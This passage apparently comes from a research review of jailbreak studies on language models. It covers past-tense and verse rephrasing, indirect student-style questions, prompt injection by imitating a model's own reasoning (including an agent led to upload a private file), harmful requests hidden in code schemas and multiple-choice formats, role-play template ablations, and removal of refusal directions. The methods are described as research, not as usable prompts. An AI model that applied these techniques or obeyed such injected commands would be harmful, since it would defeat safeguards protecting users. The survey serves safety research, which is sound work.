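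Models are sometimes right to treat a past-tense question as less harmful. A question about how people once committed a crime can have a harmless general answer, while an instruction to write a guide to committing it usually cannot. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the o1 models' answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggest.

### A retest on models from late 2025

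In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) repeated the comparison on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 requests about crimes and abuses in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and tampering with electricity meters. They phrased each one in the present, past and future tense and in a more convoluted time frame, in English and in Hausa, a West African language. Each model answered each version once. The rates below are for English.

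| Model | Future | Present | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 38% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 43% | 60% | 85% |

The past tense raised attack success on all three models by 18 to 45 points, even though the models came out more than a year after Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported the weakness and a training method that reduced it.

The high success rates for present-tense requests make the two studies hard to compare. In 2024 most models refused nearly all direct requests, but these three answered 57% on average. Some of the new requests, such as those about cheating in exams, are milder than typical benchmark requests, and the judge may have been more lenient. The retest shows that tense still affects whether models answer borderline requests, but it is weaker evidence about requests they firmly refuse.

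The future tense raised success above the level of direct requests in 2024 but lowered it here. The earlier future-tense tests allowed 20 attempts, which could explain some of the difference. Said and Sani attribute the lower rate to more cautious refusals. A prediction may also contain fewer usable instructions than an account of a past event, so the judge could label it safe even though the model did not refuse.

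Because they tested every combination of language and tense, their data also show how the two interact. Switching from English to Hausa raised GPT-5.1's rate from 38% to 70% in the present tense, but only from 83% to 85% in the past tense. The interaction is 85 − 83 − 70 + 38 = −30 points, so switching to Hausa and switching to the past tense are largely redundant on this model. On Claude 4.5 Opus, Hausa lowered the rate in all three tenses.

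### Prose against verse

Verse can make a request less direct through imagery and metaphor, even without presenting it as fictional or historical. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark into poems. They sent the prose and verse versions of each prompt once to each of 25 models from nine companies. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three judge models labeled it unsafe, and people checked a sample of the labels.

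Average success rose from 8.1% for prose to 43.1% for verse. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Verse had little effect on several models and reduced success on one, so "universal" is too strong. The paper reports an average success rate of 62% for 20 hand-written poems. It gives no rate for prose versions of the same requests, so the figure does not measure the effect of verse.

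Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which features of a poem matter. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues investigated this in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), using Qwen3-14B, an open model that was not among the original 25. Verse raised the attack success rate from 10% to 47%. The researchers then took 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts and changed one poetic feature at a time, removing it from poems that had worked and adding it to prose that the model had refused.

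No single feature decided the outcome. Removing the rhyme turned 5 of the 30 successful poems into refusals. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven the researchers had also replaced an openly harmful word to make the rhyme work, so they tested vocabulary separately. Outcomes changed when they put the harmful terms back into the poems and took them out of the prose, but not when they swapped more neutral words.

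This suggests that much of the effect of verse comes from avoiding words the model has learned to associate with refusal. However, the samples are small, and a result of 5 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%. The poems were also about three times as long as the prose. Nobody has tested prose of the same length as the poems with equally mild vocabulary, which would show whether poetic form itself adds anything.

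### Questions in place of instructions

If wording matters this much, a request might not need a story, a historical setting or verse. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*. They had Gemini rewrite harmful instructions as questions a curious student might ask about the subject, then checked by hand that the questions preserved the original aim. Most versions also had a short phrase that made the question sound academic or hypothetical.

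They used the 50 requests that remain when duplicates are removed from AdvBench's 520. The 520 requests that Bugnot and colleagues used therefore provide much less independent evidence than 520 distinct requests would. They made one attempt per request on each of 22 models. The questions succeeded 73% of the time on the 16 models that had refused every direct request. Across all 22, success rose from 12% to 75%.

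| Model | Direct request | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2% | 54% |
| o3 | 0% | 18% |

These rates come from searching for refusal phrases, a method that Souly and colleagues found overstates harmfulness. Luo and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the answers of five models, which gave similar rates of 80% to 96%. But they told it to accept any harmful or restricted content related to the original aim, which is a low bar. GPT-4 gave successful answers from the 12 most vulnerable models an average of 1.38 out of 2 for practical usefulness, so many had some practical content but were not always complete.

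In the study by Bugnot and colleagues, paraphrasing succeeded 0.2% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo, while indirect questions succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-4. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two methods request different things. A paraphrase usually still instructs the model to produce something harmful, whereas an indirect question asks for an explanation, which the model can give without carrying out the original instruction. Bugnot and colleagues would have counted such an answer as a failure if it did not do what the original request asked.

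Luo and colleagues also compared questions that used a distancing phrase, such as an appeal to curiosity, a hypothetical scenario, films or history, with questions that had none. The differences were small, and the questions sometimes worked as well without the phrase. Hypothetical wording thus adds little to a request that is already an indirect question. If that is because the indirect question already has the same effect, hypothetical wording might still affect how well a direct instruction works.

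For comparison, Luo and colleagues made harmless versions of the original requests by negating the harmful part or replacing it with something innocent. Nine models answered 75% of these harmless requests and 91% of the harmful indirect questions. The harmless versions kept much of the originals' blunt wording, so the models seem to have responded more to alarming words than to what the user wanted.

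Adding an instruction to put safety before helpfulness, with two worked examples, reversed the order. The same models then answered 58% of the harmless requests and 41% of the harmful questions. They distinguished the two sets better but also refused many more harmless requests.

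## Output formats and imitated writing styles

Rewriting a request as verse changes its form while keeping its meaning, but it also replaces many of the words, which makes the effect of form hard to isolate. Cleaner tests keep the request's wording. Some add text in a style that the model associates with a trusted source, and others ask for the answer in a set format, such as a data structure or a single letter.

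### Role tags and writing style

A chat model receives a conversation as one string of text. The software around it inserts role tags, markers that show whether a passage comes from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside tool such as a web browser. Models that reason before answering have another tag for their reasoning. Users normally can't add these markers themselves, because the software converts any they type into ordinary text. Developers train models to give each role a different level of authority. A developer's message outranks a user's, the model treats text from a web page as information rather than instructions, and it can build on its own reasoning without rechecking it.

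*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer who produced a passage mainly from its style, and calls the resulting mistakes role confusion. The attack adds a passage to a harmful request that imitates the target model's own reasoning and concludes that answering is allowed. The passage is inside the user's message, so a model that relied on role tags would treat it as an unsupported claim by the user. Another model writes a new passage for each request, so the attack is not strictly a jailbreak template. But the imitated style works like a component, because an experimenter can remove it and keep the argument.

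The experiment covered six OpenAI models and the 313 StrongREJECT requests, with one attempt per request. The models answered at most 4% of the bare requests. With imitated reasoning added, the success rate exceeded 80% on o4-mini and two open gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17% to 52% on three versions of GPT-5.

As a control, Ye and colleagues had a model rewrite each passage in ordinary language with the same content, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. The rewriting may have accidentally weakened the arguments, but that is unlikely to explain the drop, because argument quality made little difference in another of their tests. Passages that gave absurd reasons for answering, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for passages that gave plausible reasons.

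### Measuring role confusion

Ye and colleagues built role probes to measure whether a model has mistaken the source of a passage, which success rates do not show. The probes are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Ye and colleagues wrapped each of 250 passages of ordinary web text in the tags of every role in turn, and trained the probes to identify the surrounding tag. Because the text was the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. For each word, a probe gives the probability of each role.

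The researchers first applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. The model's reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

They then put the users' messages from 200 conversations inside tool tags, where a hidden command from a web page would appear. If tags determined the perceived role, the user score would fall to about zero.

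| Model | User score, correct tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tags lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 points. Ye and colleagues found that, besides style, a plain statement that the user wrote a passage raises its user score. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports that models generally mistake the source when fake content comes with fake structure.

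Models may also represent roles more accurately than these scores suggest. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) trained classifiers on model activations to distinguish instructions from data, and tested them on examples that reversed the usual link between role and surface format. The classifiers scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a baseline that used only structural features scored 0.51. But a model may hardly use the information that a classifier finds in its activations when it answers.

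### From confusion to success

Ye and colleagues next compared the scores with the outcomes of 626 attempts, half with the imitated style and half rewritten. Success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. Part of this rise repeats the earlier result, because rewriting lowers both the score and the success rate. It is unclear how much the score predicts beyond that, because the paper has conflicting success rates for gpt-oss-20b, which appears to be the model used here. One table lists 61% for the imitated passages. If that figure is right, the top group's 90% means the score also separates strong imitations from weak ones. The main results put the same model above 80%, which would leave much less for the score to explain.

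A test with an agent gives better evidence. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, including who that text named as the command's author. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The score predicted success even among versions that attributed the command to the user.

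They also removed features of the reasoning style one at a time:

| Feature removed | Reasoning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Typical pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One typical phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Typical sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All, by a full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure mattered most. The drops for pronouns, five phrases and sentence structure add up to 57 points, close to the 51-point drop for the full rewrite, so these features seem to contribute roughly independently. With 313 requests, the 3-point drop for pronouns could be due to chance.

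In all of these tests, the researchers changed the text rather than the internal score, so some of the changes might lower the score and the success rate for separate reasons. Altering the model's activations without changing the prompt would be a stronger test of whether the score affects the success rate.

In a companion article, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack. These models seem to have learned to discount text that resembles their own reasoning, without becoming better at identifying where such text came from. The researchers consider this a safety problem in itself, because a model that discounts its real reasoning may not act on it, and people who read the reasoning would then learn less about what the model will do.

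### A harmful request inside a programming exercise

Requested formats can also weaken refusal. *BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) places a harmful request in a programming exercise. The prompt contains harmless code that defines a data structure, or schema, and the model is told to predict what the program would print. To answer, the model has to invent contents for the schema's fields. The prompt also has an innocent introduction and long step-by-step instructions, while the harmful request itself stays in plain words.

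The attack succeeded on 89% of requests on average across 13 models, but on only 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas then changed one part of the attack at a time on three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma3 12B).

| Version | Success rate | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 94% | |
| No introduction | 86% | 8 |
| General schema, not tailored to the type of harm | 74% | 20 |
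| No step-by-step instructions | 72% | 22 |
| Neutral field names | 66% | 28 |
| No schema | 35% | 59 |

Removing the schema caused by far the largest fall in attack success, 59 points, but it also removed the field names and the exercise built around them. Switching to neutral field names alone accounts for almost half of that fall.

Refusals account for only part of these falls in success rate. An answer counted as a success only if the model did not refuse and gave specific, usable detail. With neutral field names, the models often completed the exercise but filled the fields with harmless content. The field names therefore affect both whether a model answers and what it writes, and the success rate combines the two effects.

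### Does the format hide the request?

A format might weaken refusal in at least three ways. It might hide the request, so the model does not detect the harm. It might give the model a technical task that leaves less capacity to assess the request. Or it might rule out the usual wording of a refusal.

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas asked three models to judge whether the BreakFun prompts were harmful. Gemma3 12B flagged 70%, Qwen3 8B 62% and Ministral 8B 50%. When the judges first had to copy out all the readable text, the rates rose to 100%, 87% and 91%. With the same procedure but no copying step, the rates were 77%, 64% and 61%. The judges still classified 99% to 100% of ordinary harmless prompts correctly, so they had not started flagging everything. The code therefore makes the harm harder to recognise, even though every word of the request is visible.

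This cannot be the whole explanation. Gemma3 flagged 70% of the prompts without help, but the attack succeeded on it 97% of the time. If both tests used the same prompts, Gemma3 recognised at least 67% of them as harmful when acting as a judge, yet still gave harmful answers when it received them directly. For Qwen3, the figure is at least 62%. However, a model told to look for harm may detect more of it than one completing a programming exercise.

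### Does the format occupy the model?

Complex output formats reduce performance on other tasks. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 56% of difficult mathematics problems when it could reason freely, 51% when it had to answer in JSON, a common data format, and 40% when the prompt demanded JSON with a long list of requirements. Results were similar with XML, another data format, so the drop is not specific to JSON's syntax.

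If assessing a request draws on the same capacity as following a format, a demanding format could also weaken refusal, but the study measured mathematical performance and did not test refusal. In BreakFun, attack success fell 22 points without the step-by-step instructions, which fits this explanation. But those instructions also demand a complete, detailed answer, which could raise success without distracting the model. Replacing them with equally long instructions for an easy task would help separate the two effects.

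### Does the format rule out refusal?

Multiple-choice questions offer a more direct test, because a list of harmful options leaves no obvious place for a refusal. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 such questions in Chinese and English and tested 14 models. On the Chinese questions, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1.0% when the question was open-ended to 31.0% when the model had to choose an option and explain its choice. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 0% to 72.3%.

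The researchers then added a fifth option, which was to refuse. The results below are for the English questions.

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Adding a refusal option removed most of the effect on five of the six models. This would be expected if the original format had ruled out refusal, but the option also reminds the model that refusing is appropriate. A general safety instruction, with the options unchanged, lowered GPT-4o's rate to the same 1.3%, so the result doesn't show whether the models needed a place to refuse or only a reminder. Llama-3.1-8B chose the refusal option only 2.0% of the time, so the lack of that option cannot explain most of its harmful answers.

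Chen and colleagues also replaced the harmful options with harmless ones. On four models, the rate of seriously harmful answers fell from 27–71% to at most 2%. They conclude that the multiple-choice format alone does not cause the failure. But a model that picks a harmless option has little opportunity to write anything harmful, so this control is weak evidence about whether the format weakens refusal.

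Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested the question format separately from the instruction about how to answer. For one test, they selected 154 questions from a set on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B usually refused these questions in open-ended form but answered them correctly as multiple choice. When the prompt included the options but no instructions, the probability that the answer would begin with the model's usual first word of refusal was about 50%. Adding a sentence that explained the multiple-choice task left the probability between 34% and 52%. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 5% in each of three wordings. For these questions, the instruction to reply with only a letter mattered much more than the presence of options.

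The third explanation could account for this result, since a single letter cannot express a refusal, but in this model the multiple-choice format seems to stop refusal from developing in the first place. If the model had only lacked the words to refuse, its internal signs of refusal should have remained. Epifantsev and colleagues compared its activations with the direction that separates prompts it refuses from prompts it answers. The similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model usually refused, but less than 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The difference was already present at layer 11, before the model settled on a letter at layers 15 to 18.

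The experiments also showed some direct competition between answering and refusing. Switching off ten attention heads that favour the answer letters raised the probability of the refusal word from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads had little effect. Without the letter instruction the probability was 50%, so these heads explain only a small part of the difference. On Qwen3-8B, switching off such heads did not bring refusal back, and the evidence from its activations was much weaker.

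### Formats enforced by software

An instruction to use a format leaves the model free to refuse anyway. Constrained decoding removes that freedom. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

new probability = old probability / total probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose a model gives 95% of its probability to words that begin a refusal and 1% to an opening bracket. If the format allows only the bracket, the bracket's probability becomes 100%. The model can then no longer start with a refusal, even though its original probabilities are unchanged.

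*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the enforced output format contained the harmful request and made the model start its answer with agreement. Success on GPT-4o rose from 1.2% to 100%. A filter that inspected the format as well as the prompt reduced it to 3.4%, so concealment from outside filters is important to the attack. But the model itself received the request in plain words and still continued. The forced agreement resembles a prefilled opening, so the test cannot separate its effect from that of the format.

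### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that a different change would restore refusals:

| Explanation | Change that should restore refusals |
|---|---|
| The format hides the request | Repeat the request in a plain sentence outside the format |
| The format occupies the model | Make the format simpler, at the same length |
| The format rules out refusal | Allow a refusal within the format |

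A factorial experiment could test all eight combinations of these three changes, with the same requests, judge and number of tries. Constrained decoding would solve the problem of the reminder, because experimenters could allow or block refusals without mentioning them in the prompt. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) points out that constrained decoding changes the permitted outputs but leaves the prompt and the model's parameters untouched. Experimenters would also need to record refusals separately from the usefulness of the answers, and to include matching harmless requests, as Chowdhury and colleagues do.

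Apparently nobody has run this experiment. BreakFun's copying test covers the first change, but on models acting as judges. Chen and colleagues made the third change, but their version also reminded the model to refuse. The factorial test by Chowdhury and colleagues can't separate the explanations either, because it varies all the response instructions together.

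## Persona, scenario and response instructions tested in every combination

Most role-play templates combine response instructions with a persona and a scenario, so the effect of the instructions may depend on the other two. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of the three components on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

They wrote four templates, each of which gives the model a professional role, such as a threat analyst or a military intelligence officer, rather than a lawless character like those in DAN and AIM. The persona component comes before the request and describes the role and its assignment. The scenario component introduces the request, for example as part of a security exercise or a historical case, and puts it in quotation marks. The response instructions come after the request.

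The 457 harmful requests came from the benchmarks AdvBench (257) and HarmBench (200). Judge models sorted the answers into three groups. Harmful compliance means concrete help towards a harmful aim, even if partial. A refusal declines and gives no such help. The third group holds everything else, such as safe discussion, irrelevant text and empty answers.

### The eight combinations

The rates below are averages over both benchmarks, all four templates and three of the models. Chowdhury and colleagues added Qwen3 later and give only some of its rates.

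| Components present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

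No component raises attack success much on its own. If the three separate gains added up, the full template would reach 35.6%, less than half its actual rate. The table below compares three ways of measuring each component's effect, all calculated from these rates.

| Component | Gain when added to the bare request | Loss when removed from the full template | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 3.8 points | 14.4 points | 15 points |
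| Scenario | 5.4 points | 29.3 points | 24 points |
| Instructions | 12.5 points | 29.7 points | 27 points |

The scenario would seem to hardly matter in an experiment that only added components to bare requests, but to matter as much as the instructions in a leave-one-out ablation.

The interaction between the scenario and the instructions depends on whether the persona is present:

without the persona: 65.8 − 19.3 − 26.4 + 13.9 = 34.0 points

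with the persona: 80.2 − 50.5 − 50.9 + 17.7 = −3.5 points

The scenario and the instructions strongly reinforce each other when there is no persona, but their effects are roughly additive when there is one. The persona also reinforces the scenario by 27.4 points when there are no instructions, and the instructions by 20.7 points when there is no scenario. The 100% ceiling explains part of why the scenario and the instructions reinforce each other less when there is a persona, since adding all three separate gains and all three pairwise interactions to the baseline would give 117.7%.

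The log-odds scale reduces this problem. Without the persona, adding the separate effects of the scenario and the instructions on that scale gives a prediction of 35%, far below the observed 66%. With the persona, the prediction is 83%, close to the observed 80%. The percentage scale therefore doesn't explain why the scenario and the instructions reinforce each other without the persona. Any two components together produce harmful compliance in at least half of cases, which leaves less for the third to add.

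Averaged over all four models, including Qwen3, adding the scenario to the instructions raises harmful compliance by 38.4 points, adding the instructions to the scenario raises it by 53.7, and adding the persona to both raises it by 12.4. The interaction between scenario and instructions is 35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 with it. The 95% interval for each of these figures is about ±2 points, but the intervals reflect only the choice of requests, and other templates or models could give quite different results. For example, the averages imply that adding the instructions to the scenario raised Qwen3's rate by about 75 points, compared with 46.5 for the other three models.

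The scenario alone added 5.4 points, far below the success rates that Bugnot and colleagues found for fiction alone. But the scenarios here have professional settings, and Xu and colleagues also found a professional frame much weaker than a novel.

The full template raised compliance more on AdvBench than on HarmBench. Without a template, the four models complied with 0% to 5% of AdvBench requests and 15% to 35% of HarmBench requests. With the full template, they complied with 86% to 97% of AdvBench requests and 68% to 86% of HarmBench requests.

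The instructions also affect what a model writes when it doesn't refuse, much as the demand for detail did in AIM. Models refuse about 24% of the time whether the prompt combines the persona with the scenario or the scenario with the instructions, but harmful compliance is 15 percentage points higher with the instructions. With the persona and scenario, a quarter of the answers neither refuse nor give harmful help.

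### Uncertain labels and harmless requests

The judges marked 16% of their labels as uncertain, mostly labels of harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far the four-model results could move if every uncertain label, and every label in the "other" group, were wrong in the least favourable direction. The effect of adding the instructions to the scenario would still be at least 17.9 points, and the effect of adding the scenario to the instructions at least 9.9. But the persona's effect could lie anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points, and the interaction without the persona from −10.2 to +64.4. Errors this one-sided are unlikely, but nobody has checked a representative sample of the labels by hand.

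The matched harmless requests raise another doubt. In later tests with two of the templates, the prompts paired the scenario and instructions with harmless counterparts of AdvBench requests, and a judge labelled 32% to 43% of the answers as harmful, depending on the model. With the persona added, the range was 20% to 33%. Chowdhury and colleagues cannot tell whether the models drifted into harmful content, wrote ambiguous text about defence, or gave acceptable answers that the judge mislabelled.

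Some of the measured effects could be false if the templates themselves make the judge more likely to label answers harmful. For Llama with the security exercise template, the judge labelled 39.5% of answers to harmless requests as harmful with the instructions alone and 31.4% with the scenario added. Because this rate fell, these doubtful labels are unlikely to explain why adding the scenario raised harmful compliance on harmful requests.

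The templates also damage answers to harmless requests. With the same scenario and instructions, only 14% of Llama's answers to these requests contained useful help, and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

### Virtuous and villainous personas

The persona contributed least of the three components, but Chowdhury and colleagues tested only professional roles. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) varied the character's morality. They took 80 characters from an existing role-play benchmark, 20 at each of four moral levels, and matched each with five harmful tasks from the persuasion prompts of Zeng and colleagues. They sent each task to eight models in three forms: alone, with a persona, and with a persona and a scenario written to suit it. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight models.

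| Character | Task alone | With persona | With persona and scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 40% | 21% | 16% |
| Flawed but good | 40% | 25% | 26% |
| Egoist | 40% | 54% | 64% |
| Villain | 40% | 55% | 63% |

A persona can therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on the character. The scenario made less difference than the persona at every level, but it helped the attack more when the character was selfish or malicious. These results are averages, and models differed widely. A villain persona without a scenario raised Qwen3-32B's rate from 58% to 90% but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 56% to 36%.

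Villains and paragons received different tasks, so Qin and colleagues checked on Qwen3-32B whether the tasks explained the gap. Attacks without a persona had a 60% success rate on both sets, so neither set was harder. They then tested each persona type on the other's tasks as well. Paragon personas had a success rate of 27% on their own tasks and 18% on the villains' tasks. Villain personas had a rate of 59% on both sets, far above the paragons' rates but no higher than without a persona. These results support the protective effect of a virtuous persona better than the harmful effect of a villainous one. Qin and colleagues present the figures as a separate check and do not explain why the villains' rate is so much lower than in the main results.

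### Harmfulness and refusal as directions

To learn what a template changes inside a model, which success rates do not show, researchers examine the model's hidden states, the lists of activations that each layer computes for every token. They can average the states for one kind of prompt and subtract the average for another kind to get a direction, which they can measure in other prompts, add to the model's states or remove from them.

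Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with harmful and harmless instructions on 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. To remove it, they subtracted each hidden state's component along it:

new state = state − (state · *u*) *u*

where *u* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With the direction removed at every layer, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When the researchers instead added the direction to the states for harmless requests, the models refused those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

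That refusal doesn't show whether the direction represents refusing or danger, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning is unclear. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed this by comparing two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

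At the end of the instruction, hidden states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, so when the model accepted harmful instructions, their hidden states resembled those of harmless ones.

To test causation, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the instructions could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The first result is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is weaker evidence because "No" also resembles a refusal. The researchers agreed, in a LessWrong discussion of a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness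 and Refusal Separately*, that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way by prompting words of refusal.

Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

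### The contrast at the request and before the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues applied the same idea to role-play. They measured hidden states at the tokens of the request and at the three to seven tokens that mark the start of the model's answer. At each place, they subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for the matching harmful ones. They did this with and without the full template and calculated

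score = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

where *r* is the harmful-harmless difference without the template and *d* is the difference with it. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A score of 1 means that the template leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and a score near 0 means that little of it remains there.

The score is the ratio of the two differences' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. For Llama on AdvBench, this is about 0.99 × 0.81 = 0.80 at the request and 0.29 × 0.47 = 0.14 at the start of the answer. The difference at the start of the answer is therefore both smaller and further from its original direction.

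The table gives average scores for AdvBench in the last quarter of each model's layers. It separates requests the model stopped refusing when the template was added from those it still refused.

| Model | At the request, refusal removed | At the start of the answer, refusal removed | At the start of the answer, still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
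| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | no such requests |

The pattern was similar on HarmBench and in Llama-3.1-70B, although the larger model still refused 65% of requests in the one template the researchers tried. In this pattern, which they call safety-relay attenuation, the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests where it reads them, but the distinction has mostly faded where it begins to answer.

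This is less surprising than it sounds because these models process text from left to right, so response instructions placed after the request cannot affect the hidden states at the request. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the high scores at the request are partly a result of this design. However, the persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could have lowered the scores.

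The low scores at the start of the answer also partly reflect the outcome itself. Zhao and colleagues found that states near the end of a prompt reflect whether the model will refuse. If so, a harmful request and a harmless one should produce similar states there when the model is about to answer both. The scores also fall from 1 to about 0.3 even when the model still refuses, so most of the drop occurs whether or not the jailbreak works. The remaining difference of 0.15 to 0.21 is the part associated with success.

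For Llama and the two Qwen models, the comparison between bare requests and templates also changed the system message, a standing instruction from the developer. The researchers included a short system message with the bare requests but left it out when they used a template. System messages can have a large effect. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B, with its refusal direction removed, gave harmful answers to 80% of requests without its default system message and 23% with it. But that message contained safety guidelines, whereas the one in this comparison only told the model to be a helpful assistant. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing message is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The eight-way test is unaffected because it treated the system message the same way in every version.

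Another weakness of this analysis, which covered three of the models, is the keyword screen used to separate refusals from non-refusals. By that screen, Gemma refused 53% of bare AdvBench requests, but the judges in the eight-way test put its refusal rate at 99% on about half of the same set. The gap may arise because the screen can count a long refusal as an answer if it also contains instructional phrases. If so, the screen excluded many of Gemma's refusals from the analysis and may have put some requests in the wrong group.

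### Restoring refusal

To test whether these hidden states influence refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues edited them without changing the prompt. In one edit, called repair, they calculated how much of the harmful-harmless difference the template had removed at the start of the answer, then added it back at a single layer. With the strongest settings on AdvBench, Llama refused all the harmful requests that the template had made it answer. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of such requests and Qwen2.5 71% to 100%, depending on the template. Repair raised Qwen3's refusal rate by about 100 percentage points with two templates, but by only 0.2 with the military one.

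They also tried the reverse on bare requests, weakening the original difference, and up to 97% of the refusals disappeared. The two edits show that these states can control refusal. But the researchers report the best result from many layers and strengths, and they built and tested the edits on the same requests. At the strongest settings for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the repairs also added more than the template had taken away, and the edits to bare requests reversed the difference instead of just cancelling it.

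In a second set of edits, the researchers targeted single components, and built and tested the edits on different requests. For prompts with a scenario and instructions, they shifted the hidden states at the start of the answer towards the average for prompts with the instructions alone. They applied the same shift to harmless requests. The changes below are averages over two templates and two layers, which they edited separately.

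| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 points | +33.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 points | +87.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 points | +13.9 points |
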